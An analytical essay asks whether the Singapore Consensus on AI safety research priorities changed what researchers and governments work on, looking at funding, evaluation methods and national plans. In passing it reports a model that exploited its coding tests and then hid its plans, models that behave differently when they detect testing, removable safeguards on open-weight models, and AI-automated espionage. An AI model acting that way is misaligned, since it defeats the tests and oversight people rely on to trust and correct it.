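# Do international consensus research agendas change what AI safety researchers work on?

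## What a consensus research agenda is and what would show that it had an effect

A consensus research agenda is a document in which experts from several countries and organisations name the research they agree is needed. The best-known example in artificial intelligence (AI) is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which scientists and officials from rival countries published in May 2025 and revised in July 2026. People write such agendas in the hope of steering money and effort. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who produced the revision, hope it will "inform research funding". An agenda has an effect on AI safety researchers if they work on different things than they would have without it.

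Influence, in this sense, is the difference between what researchers did and what they would have done without the document. *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation Report* (2024), which Frontier Economics wrote for a British funding body, explains that evaluators of research policy can't observe what would have happened without an intervention, so they have to estimate it. The estimate is harder than usual for AI safety because the field is growing so fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports 34 AI safety papers at the venues it covers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. At that rate of growth, most topics on any agenda published in 2025 would have gained papers afterwards even if the agenda had not existed.

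### Who does the research and who pays for it

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes technical AI safety research as work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended, studying their internal computations (interpretability), removing hazardous knowledge from them (unlearning), and monitoring them after release. It does not include research on AI policy. People in the field disagree about what else to exclude. Arb Research's 2025 review of the field counted only technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. It left out misuse, security and the resilience of society, all of which the Singapore Consensus covers. Any measure of how much of the field an agenda covers therefore depends on which definition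 is used.

Four kinds of organisation employ AI safety researchers. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own safety teams. Universities do much of the work that doesn't require access to the largest models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives interpretability as an example, and adds that it yields publishable papers, which academics need. The third kind is nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which is known for its work on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. The fourth is AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have one, though the British institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

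Companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay for their own institutes. Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), no other funder with a 2025 figure gave more than about $60 million that year, although many of the figures are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own investigations rather than open applications. Whether a consensus list redirects a large part of the field's grant money could therefore depend on whether a few dozen grantmakers at one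 organisation read it and are persuaded.

### How it differs from an assessment, a funder's agenda and a treaty

The document most similar to the Singapore Consensus is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the summit governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It describes what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose (from malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society) and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Its scope is narrower than the first edition's, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

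An assessment sums up what scientists know, while an agenda names what they should find out next. The two overlap, because every gap in knowledge that an assessment records also suggests research to fill it. The Singapore Consensus takes much of its material from the Report and describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to it.

A consensus research agenda has no budget or legal force, unlike a funder's agenda, which comes with money, or a treaty, which creates obligations for the states that join it. In Project Tailwind, for instance, Coefficient Giving lists AI safety initiatives it would like to see and makes offers of between $200,000 and more than $200 million to people who will start them. Contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus took part in their individual capacities, so their participation did not commit their employers to anything. Any influence such a document has therefore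 depends on people who are free to ignore it.

How much a consensus research agenda helps its readers depends on whether it is an inventory, which lists topics without ordering them or leaving any out, or a ranking, which shows which topics to put first when money or people are short. *Expert Survey* (2025) sought a ranking to guide funders. It asked specialists which technical problems, if tackled, would most reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Funders can use a ranking to decide what to drop. An inventory is easier to agree on. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus endorsed a long list of objectives but did not all agree on how to prioritise them.

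### Five routes from a list to a change in research

The most obvious way for an agenda to affect research is through grant money. A funder reads the list and writes a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply for grants with a stated scope, around some of its topics. Evidence from other fields suggests that such calls change what people work on less than one might expect. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that it takes a substantial sum to shift a scientist's work even slightly. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the same work, reports that the call's similarity to the scientist's earlier research mattered much more than the amount on offer. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly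 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A funder who copies a list into a call will therefore mostly hear from people who were already working on those topics. Their groups may grow, but few outsiders will switch. Switching may be cheaper in AI safety, where much of the work needs computers and not a specialised laboratory.

Government institutes can act on a research agenda without a funding call, because their directors decide what employees work on. A director who takes the agenda seriously can reassign staff within weeks.

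The international character of a consensus agenda matters most for joint projects, because a company or ministry that writes its own list cannot supply its rivals' agreement to it. The Singapore Consensus uses the phrase "area of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share without giving up much, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. One of its examples is agreed methods for evaluating risks. A list of such areas might give institutes from several countries a subject for a joint exercise, in which they test the same AI systems with shared methods.

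Individual researchers also make choices that no funder or director makes for them. A doctoral student may find a thesis topic in an agenda's list. Established scientists seem to change direction for a mix of reasons, many of them unplanned. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who credited chance findings, failed experiments, collaborators, sudden demands from their institutions and funding flexible enough to let them explore. Public health priorities drew some of them towards particular diseases, but were only one influence among many. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

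Finally, a topic may gain standing when eminent people name it. Reviewers may then take papers on it more seriously, and departments may be more willing to hire people who study it. The best evidence that recognition is associated with growth comes from prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, found that ten years after a prize, the topics associated with it produced about 40% more papers than comparable topics without one. In the part of their sample where they could check NIH funding, it did not explain the difference. However, a prize is a much clearer signal than an item in a long list, because it singles out a few people and their topics. Growth was also greater when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or carried money.

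### Three traps in judging influence

A list may copy its topics from work already under way. Song and colleagues say they drew on existing research priorities from the British institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST, among others. If the British institute later funds a topic on the list, it may be carrying out its own earlier plan.

Many grants can fall under a research agenda even if the agenda had no effect. Suppose that researchers in some field study 100 topics equally, and a committee publishes a list covering 80 of them. The next year, funders award 500 grants, choosing exactly as they would have without the list. About 400 of the grants, or 80%, will fall under it. The committee could truthfully say that 80% of grants support its priorities, but this wouldn't be evidence of the list's effect, because the list already covered 80% of the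 field. If funders then doubled their spending and awarded 1,000 grants, about 800 would fall under the list, twice as many as before, and the committee would still have changed nothing. Only a change in the share, say from 80% to 90%, would need explaining, and the list would be just one possible explanation.

The same events can shape both a consensus agenda and what researchers work on. When Bengio and colleagues revised the Singapore Consensus, they gave cyberattacks new prominence, partly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, had proved much better at hacking than its predecessors. A researcher who took up cyber defence that summer could have been responding to the same news without having read the document. Funders respond to events too. Coefficient Giving attributes the expansion of its AI grants to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI systems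 that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and a growing belief that transformative AI may arrive soon, and it does not cite any consensus document as a reason.

The people who write the list may be the people who later act on it. Contributors in 2025 included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and of two funders, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The 2026 contributors included Jaan Tallinn, who finances another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When one of these organisations backs a listed topic, its staff may have learned from the list, or they may have written their existing plans into it. International documents also lend each other less support when they share contributors. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the steering committee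 of the Singapore Consensus, and two of the Consensus's lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the Report. Some contributors may have changed their minds because of the meeting in Singapore, which could have had the same effect even if nothing had been published.

### What would count as evidence

The weakest sign of influence is a passing citation, which mentions the agenda without connecting it to any decision. It shows that someone has heard of the agenda. Such mentions take little effort and are common in ministers' speeches and the opening paragraphs of papers.

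A citation is better evidence of influence when a funder or an institute links the agenda to a choice that could have gone another way, such as the scope of a call for proposals or a work plan. Officials like to cite prestigious documents in support of what they had already decided, so the evidence is stronger if something also changed, such as a topic being added since last year's plan or a budget line moving. A lack of citations is weaker evidence against influence than it seems, since a student who picks a topic because the agenda made it respectable will rarely cite the agenda.

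The strongest evidence is a measured shift against a comparison group: listed topics grow faster than unlisted topics that had kept pace with them until the list appeared. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates this kind of before-and-after comparison as good evidence where the two groups have a record of moving in parallel, and treats comparison with an unmatched group as weaker. Jin and colleagues show how to do it. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline whose growth, on six measures, had been statistically indistinguishable in every one of the ten years before the prize. They then calculated

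Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Ỹ),

where Y is the output of the prizewinning topic in a given year and Ỹ the average for its matches. A value of zero means no difference. For papers, Δ stood at 0.335 ten years after the prize, and since e^0.335 is about 1.40, that is the 40% gap. The three authors still decline to call the relationship causal. Prize committees may favour topics that insiders already expect to take off, and matching on past growth cannot rule that out. The same doubt would hang over a list, whose writers are trying to name what will matter next.

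Applying this test to a consensus research agenda raises two further difficulties. First, the test compares listed topics with unlisted ones, and a complete inventory leaves none unlisted. An evaluator would have to compare topics that the writers stressed with topics they only mentioned. Second, the full effect may take years to appear. Prizewinning topics began to pull ahead within a year, but the gap grew to 17–30% after five years and 25–55% after ten, depending on the measure. The Singapore Consensus is nineteen months old, so finding no shift in the papers published so far would be only weak evidence that none is coming.

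## The Singapore Consensus: how it was written and what it asks for

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit, part of a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, as saying that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The next summit, in India, was not due until 2026, so Singapore's government organised its own meeting sooner. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the country's digital industries, invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent staff.

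The organisers therefore had a diplomatic aim as well as a scientific one. The meeting was part of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a series that began in 2023. The resulting document, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" about technical research. People who want to demonstrate consensus have a reason to include every topic that someone values and to avoid arguing over which topics matter most.

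### How the 2025 edition was written

An expert planning committee of eight academics prepared a draft before the meeting. Its members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Tegmark. Every participant received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The revised version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. That left little time for rethinking, so most of the structure probably came from the committee's draft.

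Song and colleagues mention no vote, survey or scoring of topics. They tried to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions", which suggests that a participant could get a topic added more easily than removed. They include a glossary explaining how the document uses terms such as "alignment", but don't claim that its definitions are better than anyone else's.

Participants could also agree on research while disagreeing about risk. The best example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. They treat this disagreement as a reason for more research on how to assess the risk. A sceptic and a pessimist can both accept that conclusion, but they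 would probably give the work very different shares of a budget, because the amount worth spending depends on how likely the danger is.

### Where the topics came from

The committee built its draft from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other documents, which Song and colleagues name. Several are academic surveys of open problems, the oldest from 2021. Others set out the plans or advice of organisations that fund or conduct research. They include the British institute's list of priority areas for its Challenge Fund grants, Anthropic's page of recommended research directions, OpenAI's statement of how it thinks about safety, NIST's guidelines on preventing the misuse of AI models, and Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people).

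Later work by these organisations on a listed topic may therefore be a continuation of their own plans. A convincing case for influence would start with a topic that an organisation took up after May 2025 and that was missing from, or minor in, its own earlier document.

Some entries describe research that the contributors were already doing. One proposes calculating how reliably a chain of weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, and cites a research programme by Tegmark and three co-authors, two of whom also contributed to the Consensus. Another is "Scientist AI", a proposal by Bengio and others for an AI system that pursues no goals of its own and estimates whether another system's planned action would be unsafe. Both entries remain in the 2026 edition. More papers on either topic would be weak evidence that the Consensus influenced research, because these researchers already had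 reason to continue the work.

### What the 2025 edition asks for

The 2025 edition covers three research areas, which roughly follow the life of an AI system: assessing its risks, developing it and controlling it after release.

Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. One method is the uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with help from an AI system. The Singapore Consensus also calls for research on metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests of AI systems are imprecise, hard to repeat and often poor at predicting behaviour in the real world. Insurers have methods for calculating risk, but these work best for harms with a clear monetary value. The Singapore Consensus also asks for ways to give outside auditors enough access to test a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft.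 Ideally, audits would be double-blind, so that the auditor cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the auditor runs.

Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it and checking the result. Deciding what it should do is hard because a system can follow its instructions exactly and still miss their purpose. In a case that Song and colleagues describe, a model found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. The items on building systems include tamper resistance for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data are often enough to undo their safeguards. For checking, the edition recommends "model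 organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether a safety method detects it.

Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary. It includes off-switches, which are difficult to build for a system that runs on many machines or does something critical, such as driving, that another system must take over. Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker systems might supervise stronger ones, for instance by having strong systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. Other items concern more than a single system, such as logs of AI agents' actions that investigators could use after an accident. One paragraph at the end covers research on how society can withstand AI-related disruption.

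Most entries describe a technique, explain why current versions fall short and name "frontiers" for future work. They do not say how much progress would be enough, how long it might take or what it would cost. Researchers can find dozens of problems to work on, but no help in choosing between topics such as metrology and off-switches.

The edition excludes policy research and deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The 2026 edition adds that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are out of scope. The remaining scope is still very broad, ranging from deepfakes, employment and mental health to the control of systems far more capable than people.

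### Areas of mutual interest

Song and colleagues also label some topics "areas of mutual interest," citing a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety. They apply the label to setting risk thresholds (levels of danger at which a developer must act), some testing for dangerous capabilities, recording serious incidents, and assessing how well risk-management frameworks perform.

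Companies have a mutual interest in sharing only some of what they learn from testing for dangerous capabilities. A company that finds its new model could help criminals around the world has a reason to warn others so they can prepare. It has less reason to share techniques for drawing out even more dangerous abilities, presumably because criminals could use them too. Tegmark made a similar distinction when he told Davies that companies want to share their safety concerns and can do so without giving away their "secret sauce".

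By 2026 the label covered more. Bengio and colleagues add four topics:

- filters that keep child sexual abuse material and instructions for bioweapons out of training data
- managing the risks of open-weight models
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets
- common technical standards for AI agents

They also loosen the definition of an area of mutual interest. In 2025 it was information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely", and in 2026 it was information that they "have minimal downside risks in collaborating on". A developer with little to lose by cooperating may still not bother to start, so the 2026 definition gives less reason to expect that rivals will work together.

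The label helps anyone planning a joint project, but it identifies topics that are easy to share, which may not be the most important ones. Training-data filters are easy to share because no developer benefits from having abuse material in its data. Scalable oversight could matter far more if loss of control is likely. But Bengio and colleagues warn that its methods could also help developers build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor, and a company might hesitate to give a competitor that help.

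### What changed in July 2026

IMDA held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The revised edition followed in July. All eight planners from 2025 returned, and six new members brought the steering committee to 14. The new members included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies. Three others came from Chinese organisations: Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. They raised the number of members from Chinese organisations from two of eight to five of 14. The contributors also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 list has nobody from a large Chinese technology company.

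A broader membership makes the document more credible as an agreement between rivals. It could also make ranking priorities harder, because more organisations with different interests have to accept the result. But the contributors did single out the risks of open-weight models, an awkward subject because Alibaba has released many such models.

As in 2025, Bengio and colleagues drew on the International AI Safety Report and on other organisations' research priorities. This time they do not list the other documents in their account of the process, which makes it harder to tell which topics came from existing plans.

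The largest change to the structure is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that safeguards do not prevent. Some of its material, such as methods for identifying AI-generated content and tracing the origin of models, was in the control area in 2025. The single paragraph on resilience has become a longer section on responding to incidents, with goals such as steering AI development towards tools that help defenders more than attackers. Another section covers infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, including ways for agents to establish reputations and make contracts.

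Bengio and colleagues then single out three priorities:

- **Misuse.** They want research on preventing and withstanding cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and sexual abuse imagery made with AI.
- **Open-weight models.** By their estimate these are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models, and users can remove their safeguards.
- **AI that undermines oversight.** Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result, which makes the test less trustworthy. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so the people in charge may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

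A note for policymakers groups the research under seven concerns, including cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and loss of control. For each concern, it describes what is at stake and lists the research directions experts consider most urgent. For biological and chemical weapons, these include uplift studies, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models that are hard to reverse, and worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders. A government department responsible for one of these concerns can find the relevant research without reading the whole report.

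The 2026 edition also has a companion report on AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human involvement. It sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The principles are mainly guidance for companies that build or use agents now, but the report also identifies open research problems. If a company adopts one of the principles, the Consensus may have changed how the company deploys AI without changing what any researcher studies.

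### The reasons for the changes

Bengio and colleagues justify the revisions by citing incidents and new capabilities. They made resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They put more weight on cyberattacks because attackers had used an Anthropic model to automate much of an espionage campaign in 2025, and because newer models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Suicides and other crises among chatbot users led them to stress broad testing for unknown risks before release. The companion report responds to the rapid spread of AI agents and to companies' reluctance to use agents they do not trust.

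Bengio and colleagues also cite research published since the first edition. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked for a better understanding of how training data affects a model's behaviour. The 2026 edition reports an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than models given safeguards after their initial training. Research on a listed topic had therefore progressed, but Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the list prompted this or any of the other research they cite.

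Their main report also does not name a grant, joint project or institute work plan that followed from the 2025 edition. This omission is only weak evidence that there was nothing to report. A second edition might be expected to mention such successes, especially since its organisers hoped to "drive investment" in safety research, but the main report reviews the state of the science and does not set out to evaluate the Consensus. At the May meeting, Singapore's digital minister welcomed "offers of funding" for projects prioritised through the Consensus but did not name the funders (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*).

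Bengio and colleagues also question whether a lack of research is the main problem. They think established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies use them. A research agenda can do little about such harms, even if every funder adopts it. They call for stronger incentives, accountability and reporting requirements, which are matters of policy rather than technical research.

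### Whether either edition ranks its topics

The organisers present the Consensus as a statement of priorities. SCAI describes the 2025 meeting as an occasion to "set priorities", and IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes the first edition as a set of problems "considered to be of highest priority". In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials say it is "not merely a list of ideas". A ranking would put some topics first and leave others out. It might also specify how much to spend on each topic and who should do the work.

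The 2025 edition does none of this, so by the definitions used here it is an inventory. It orders topics by the stages of developing an AI system, not by importance, and it calls so many of them "key" or "central" that the words don't help a reader choose between them. It contains no budgets and assigns no research to any organisation. Its scope excludes policy research and most narrow AI, but it rejects nothing within that scope. The entry on model organisms is one of the few that could help a funder choose, because in it Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little work on the subject.

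The 2026 edition goes somewhat further by naming three priorities, but they are so broad that it refers readers to all four areas of the report for them, and to three for misuse alone. The policymakers' note is not much more selective. It cites 16 of the 21 numbered topics at the main report's most detailed level, either as priorities or as research that matters across several concerns.

The five that it does not cite are more revealing:

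- truthfulness and honesty
- cooperation among AI agents
- mathematical guarantees of safety
- interpretability and related ways of understanding how models work
- infrastructure and institutions for agents

The last of these may be missing only because of a faulty cross-reference, since the note does ask for ways to identify agents. The omission of interpretability is more surprising, because the subject is popular among academics. Bengio and colleagues write in the main report that it is unclear how much practical value interpretability offers beyond simpler methods, which may explain the omission. A funder could take this as advice to spend less on interpretability, but the report does not recommend that.

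A few judgements elsewhere in the edition would help someone allocate a limited budget. Bengio and colleagues write that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months, and that researchers greatly neglect AI's effects on society. They consider the science of child safety comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. That implies that extra money for new research might do more good elsewhere. But the edition still has no budgets, and it assigns tasks only to broad groups such as companies and governments.

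Several topics that had their own entries in 2025 also no longer have them in the 2026 main report. They include model organisms, precise editing of a model's behaviour, protection against people who train a copycat model on another model's answers, and corrigibility, the study of how to make a powerful system let people correct it or shut it down. The writers may have decided that these topics mattered less, or they may have needed the space. Bengio and colleagues explain what they added but not what they removed, so a researcher in one of these fields cannot tell whether the contributors meant to discourage the work.

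The contributors' views on priorities are equally unclear. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues welcome a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities". In the conclusion, they write that "Not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the objectives. Both can be true if the contributors agree on which topics belong on the list but disagree on their order. Suppose ten experts all think topics A, B and C need research, but five would fund A first and the other five C. Their agreement on the list doesn't help a funder who can afford only one topic choose between them. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many contributors disagreed or about what. The dispute might concern a few minor topics, or whether preventing today's misuse should come before preparing for a loss of control.

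## What governments did with the Singapore Consensus

The officials behind the Singapore Consensus hoped governments would act on it. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), staff of Singapore's IMDA suggest that countries use it as a "globally aligned research roadmap". They think it could encourage universities to take up advanced safety research and give members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) a common language for coordinating research and regulation.

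All of this depends on other people's decisions. The officials invite readers to explore technical collaborations, but they don't say that Singapore will fund any topic on the list, or that another government has agreed to. Evidence that governments followed the roadmap would be a decision-linked citation, which ties the Consensus to a choice such as the scope of a grant call. Singapore is the most likely place to find one, because its government organised both meetings, its officials helped run them, and its budget for AI research is growing. If the Consensus had little effect on that budget, a large effect on the budgets of less involved governments would be surprising.

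### The ministers' roundtable of May 2025

Singapore presented the Consensus to other governments within three weeks of publishing it. On 28 May 2025 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, chaired a closed-door roundtable of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. TechNode Global, a technology news site, described the Consensus as the planned "foundation" for the meeting, which was meant to help turn technical research into practical policy.

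Teo's own account is in the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which oversees IMDA. Experts presented the three research areas of the 2025 edition, and participants acknowledged the document as important for future conversations among governments, companies and researchers. The summary cites the document only in passing and records no commitment to study or fund a particular topic.

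Participants also stressed the need for joint research by companies and universities, with government funding. That comes closer to a decision about research, but the summary leaves out which countries would pay, how much, and for what. It is also the host's account of a private meeting, so it would not show whether a delegation disagreed or said little.

The Consensus helped set the agenda for the roundtable, and some officials may have left with new ideas about what their countries should fund. If so, the effect would appear in national research plans, such as the one Singapore published eight months later.

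### Singapore's research plan of January 2026

On 24 January 2026 Singapore announced its updated National AI Research and Development Plan. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) explains that the money will cover 2025 to 2030 and go to fundamental research, applied research and talent. The fundamental research will take place in new Research Centres of Excellence, with four priority areas:

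- responsible AI
- resource-efficient AI
- emerging AI methodologies
- general-purpose AI

According to the news site Mothership (2026), responsible AI here includes safeguards against the risks of AI and ways to protect AI systems from people who try to exploit them. The Consensus recommends research on both. The government that organised the Consensus was therefore now funding some of the same research, which makes the plan the most promising candidate for an effect of the Consensus.

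However, Singapore was interested in responsible AI before the Consensus. The December 2023 version of its National AI Strategy already aimed to make AI systems reliable, safe and responsibly used, according to a later government update. That goal may well be why Singapore funded research on responsible AI in 2026, and the same interest could also explain why it organised the Consensus.

We also can't infer much from the size of the plan. Singapore invested more than S$500 million in AI research from 2019 to 2023, or roughly S$100 million a year (Malay Mail, 2026). The new plan comes to roughly S$200 million a year, so funding for responsible AI would double even if its share of the budget stayed the same. The ministry's announcement gives no separate figure for responsible AI, so we can't tell from it whether that share grew.

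The announcement also does not mention the Consensus, but it leaves the details of the research areas to an annex, so it does not rule out a link on its own. Teo could easily have made the connection when she launched the plan that evening before researchers and officials. Her speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026), mentions both the Consensus and the plan without connecting them. The Consensus comes up in a story about her week at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where she and Singapore's president had met Yoshua Bengio to discuss responsible AI.

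Teo justifies the plan's priorities by Singapore's own needs. She spends the most time on resource-efficient AI, because the country has little room for more data centres and has promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. She briefly mentions responsible AI as another fundamental challenge. To judge the plan's success, she points to a lively and close-knit research community, with 40 events in that week's programme. She does not mention progress on any problem in the Consensus.

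Responsible AI is also a broad heading, so the people who run the new centres could use the Consensus to choose projects within it, even if the Consensus had no part in the choice of heading. Funders could do the same with grant calls. AI Singapore, the national research programme, issued one to local universities and institutes, the *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE JOINT GRANT CALL 2025*. The governance side of the programme aims to ensure that people can trust AI and that it benefits humanity. An aim that broad would lead to many projects on Consensus topics anyway, so overlap would be little evidence that the Consensus influenced which projects were chosen.

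### Whether to hold a second meeting

In the same speech, Teo said the government was still "assessing the need for a second edition" of the meeting that produced the Consensus, and considering how to make it useful. IMDA officials had described the Consensus as a living document that would change with the technology. More than eight months after it came out, however, their minister had not yet committed to updating it.

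The remark suggests that no important decision depended on a revised list. If Singapore's funders had been using the Consensus to plan their spending, they would have needed to keep it current, and Teo would have had an obvious answer to her question about usefulness. This inference is modest, because ministers should ask whether a conference is worth repeating, and Singapore did hold the second meeting four months later. The government may also have cared more about giving Chinese and Western researchers a place to talk than about anything funders did with the document.

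### The national AI strategy

The best evidence about Singapore is the update to its National AI Strategy, which the government published on 20 May 2026, after officials had had a year to use the 2025 edition of the Consensus. The update covers both AI research and international diplomacy, so the government could easily have used it to link the Consensus to the research budget.

Singapore's government mentions the Consensus only in the chapter on the country's standing abroad, alongside its work at AI summits and the United Nations. It writes there that the Consensus "has since been cited internationally" as a practical contribution to the safety research agenda, but does not name anyone who cited it. The research chapter describes the S$1 billion plan and the new centres without mentioning the Consensus. In the chapter on making AI trustworthy, the government promises to invest in "AI safety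 and security research", partly through those centres, but does not mention the Consensus there either.

A year after publication, the achievement the government reported was that people had cited the Consensus. A grant programme or a new line of research would have been more impressive, and the writers had every reason to include one if they knew of one. The chapter's stated aim is to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted hub for international discussion and collaboration, and the Consensus fits that aim well even if it never affects a grant.

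This is fairly strong evidence that the 2025 edition had little direct effect on Singapore's national research priorities, but weaker evidence about smaller decisions. A whole-of-government strategy leaves out most of what officials read, and it would not mention a programme manager who took a project idea from the Consensus. Different teams may also have written the chapters on research and diplomacy. The update came out one day after the second meeting ended, too soon to show any effect of the 2026 edition.

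### Uptake in China and elsewhere

Outside Singapore, the clearest sign of official interest is that governments let their staff take part. Bengio and colleagues' list of contributors for 2026 includes people from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the European Union's AI Office, the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes and the United Nations Development Programme. The contributors took part as individuals, so their involvement does not show that any of these bodies adopted the Consensus.

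China is the most important case, because the Consensus is supposed to bring rivals together. Chinese organisations played a large part in the 2026 edition. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Four others came from the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, which also had Zhou Bowen on the steering committee. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, supplied one of the three lead writers and two members of the secretariat.

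All this gave Chinese experts influence over the Consensus. It is harder to tell whether the Consensus then influenced research in China, because some of the researchers helped to write the list. The companion report on AI agents, by Bengio and colleagues, raises a similar difficulty. It describes how China, the United States, the EU and Singapore already govern agents, so a later Chinese rule that resembles the report could be a continuation of earlier Chinese policy.

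Contributor lists do not show whether China, India, Japan, South Korea or the EU took up the Consensus. Better evidence for any of them would be a research programme, national standard or laboratory work plan that named the Consensus as a reason for choosing a topic.

Singapore is well placed to promote the Consensus in Southeast Asia because it leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and will chair ASEAN in 2027. But the regional work that IMDA's officials describe is mostly guidance rather than research. The ASEAN guides on AI governance and ethics cover how organisations can design and use AI responsibly, and the officials say the guides draw partly on global principles such as the OECD's. A regional exercise that tested AI models in local languages and against local values is closer to research, but the officials present it as part of Singapore's wider efforts, not as a result of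 the Consensus.

Singapore's plans for its year as chair also suggest that a research agenda is not its priority. In its strategy update, Singapore promises to move "beyond frameworks and playbooks" and help ASEAN countries put AI to use. This may help countries with few AI researchers more than a research agenda would, but it would do little to change what researchers study.

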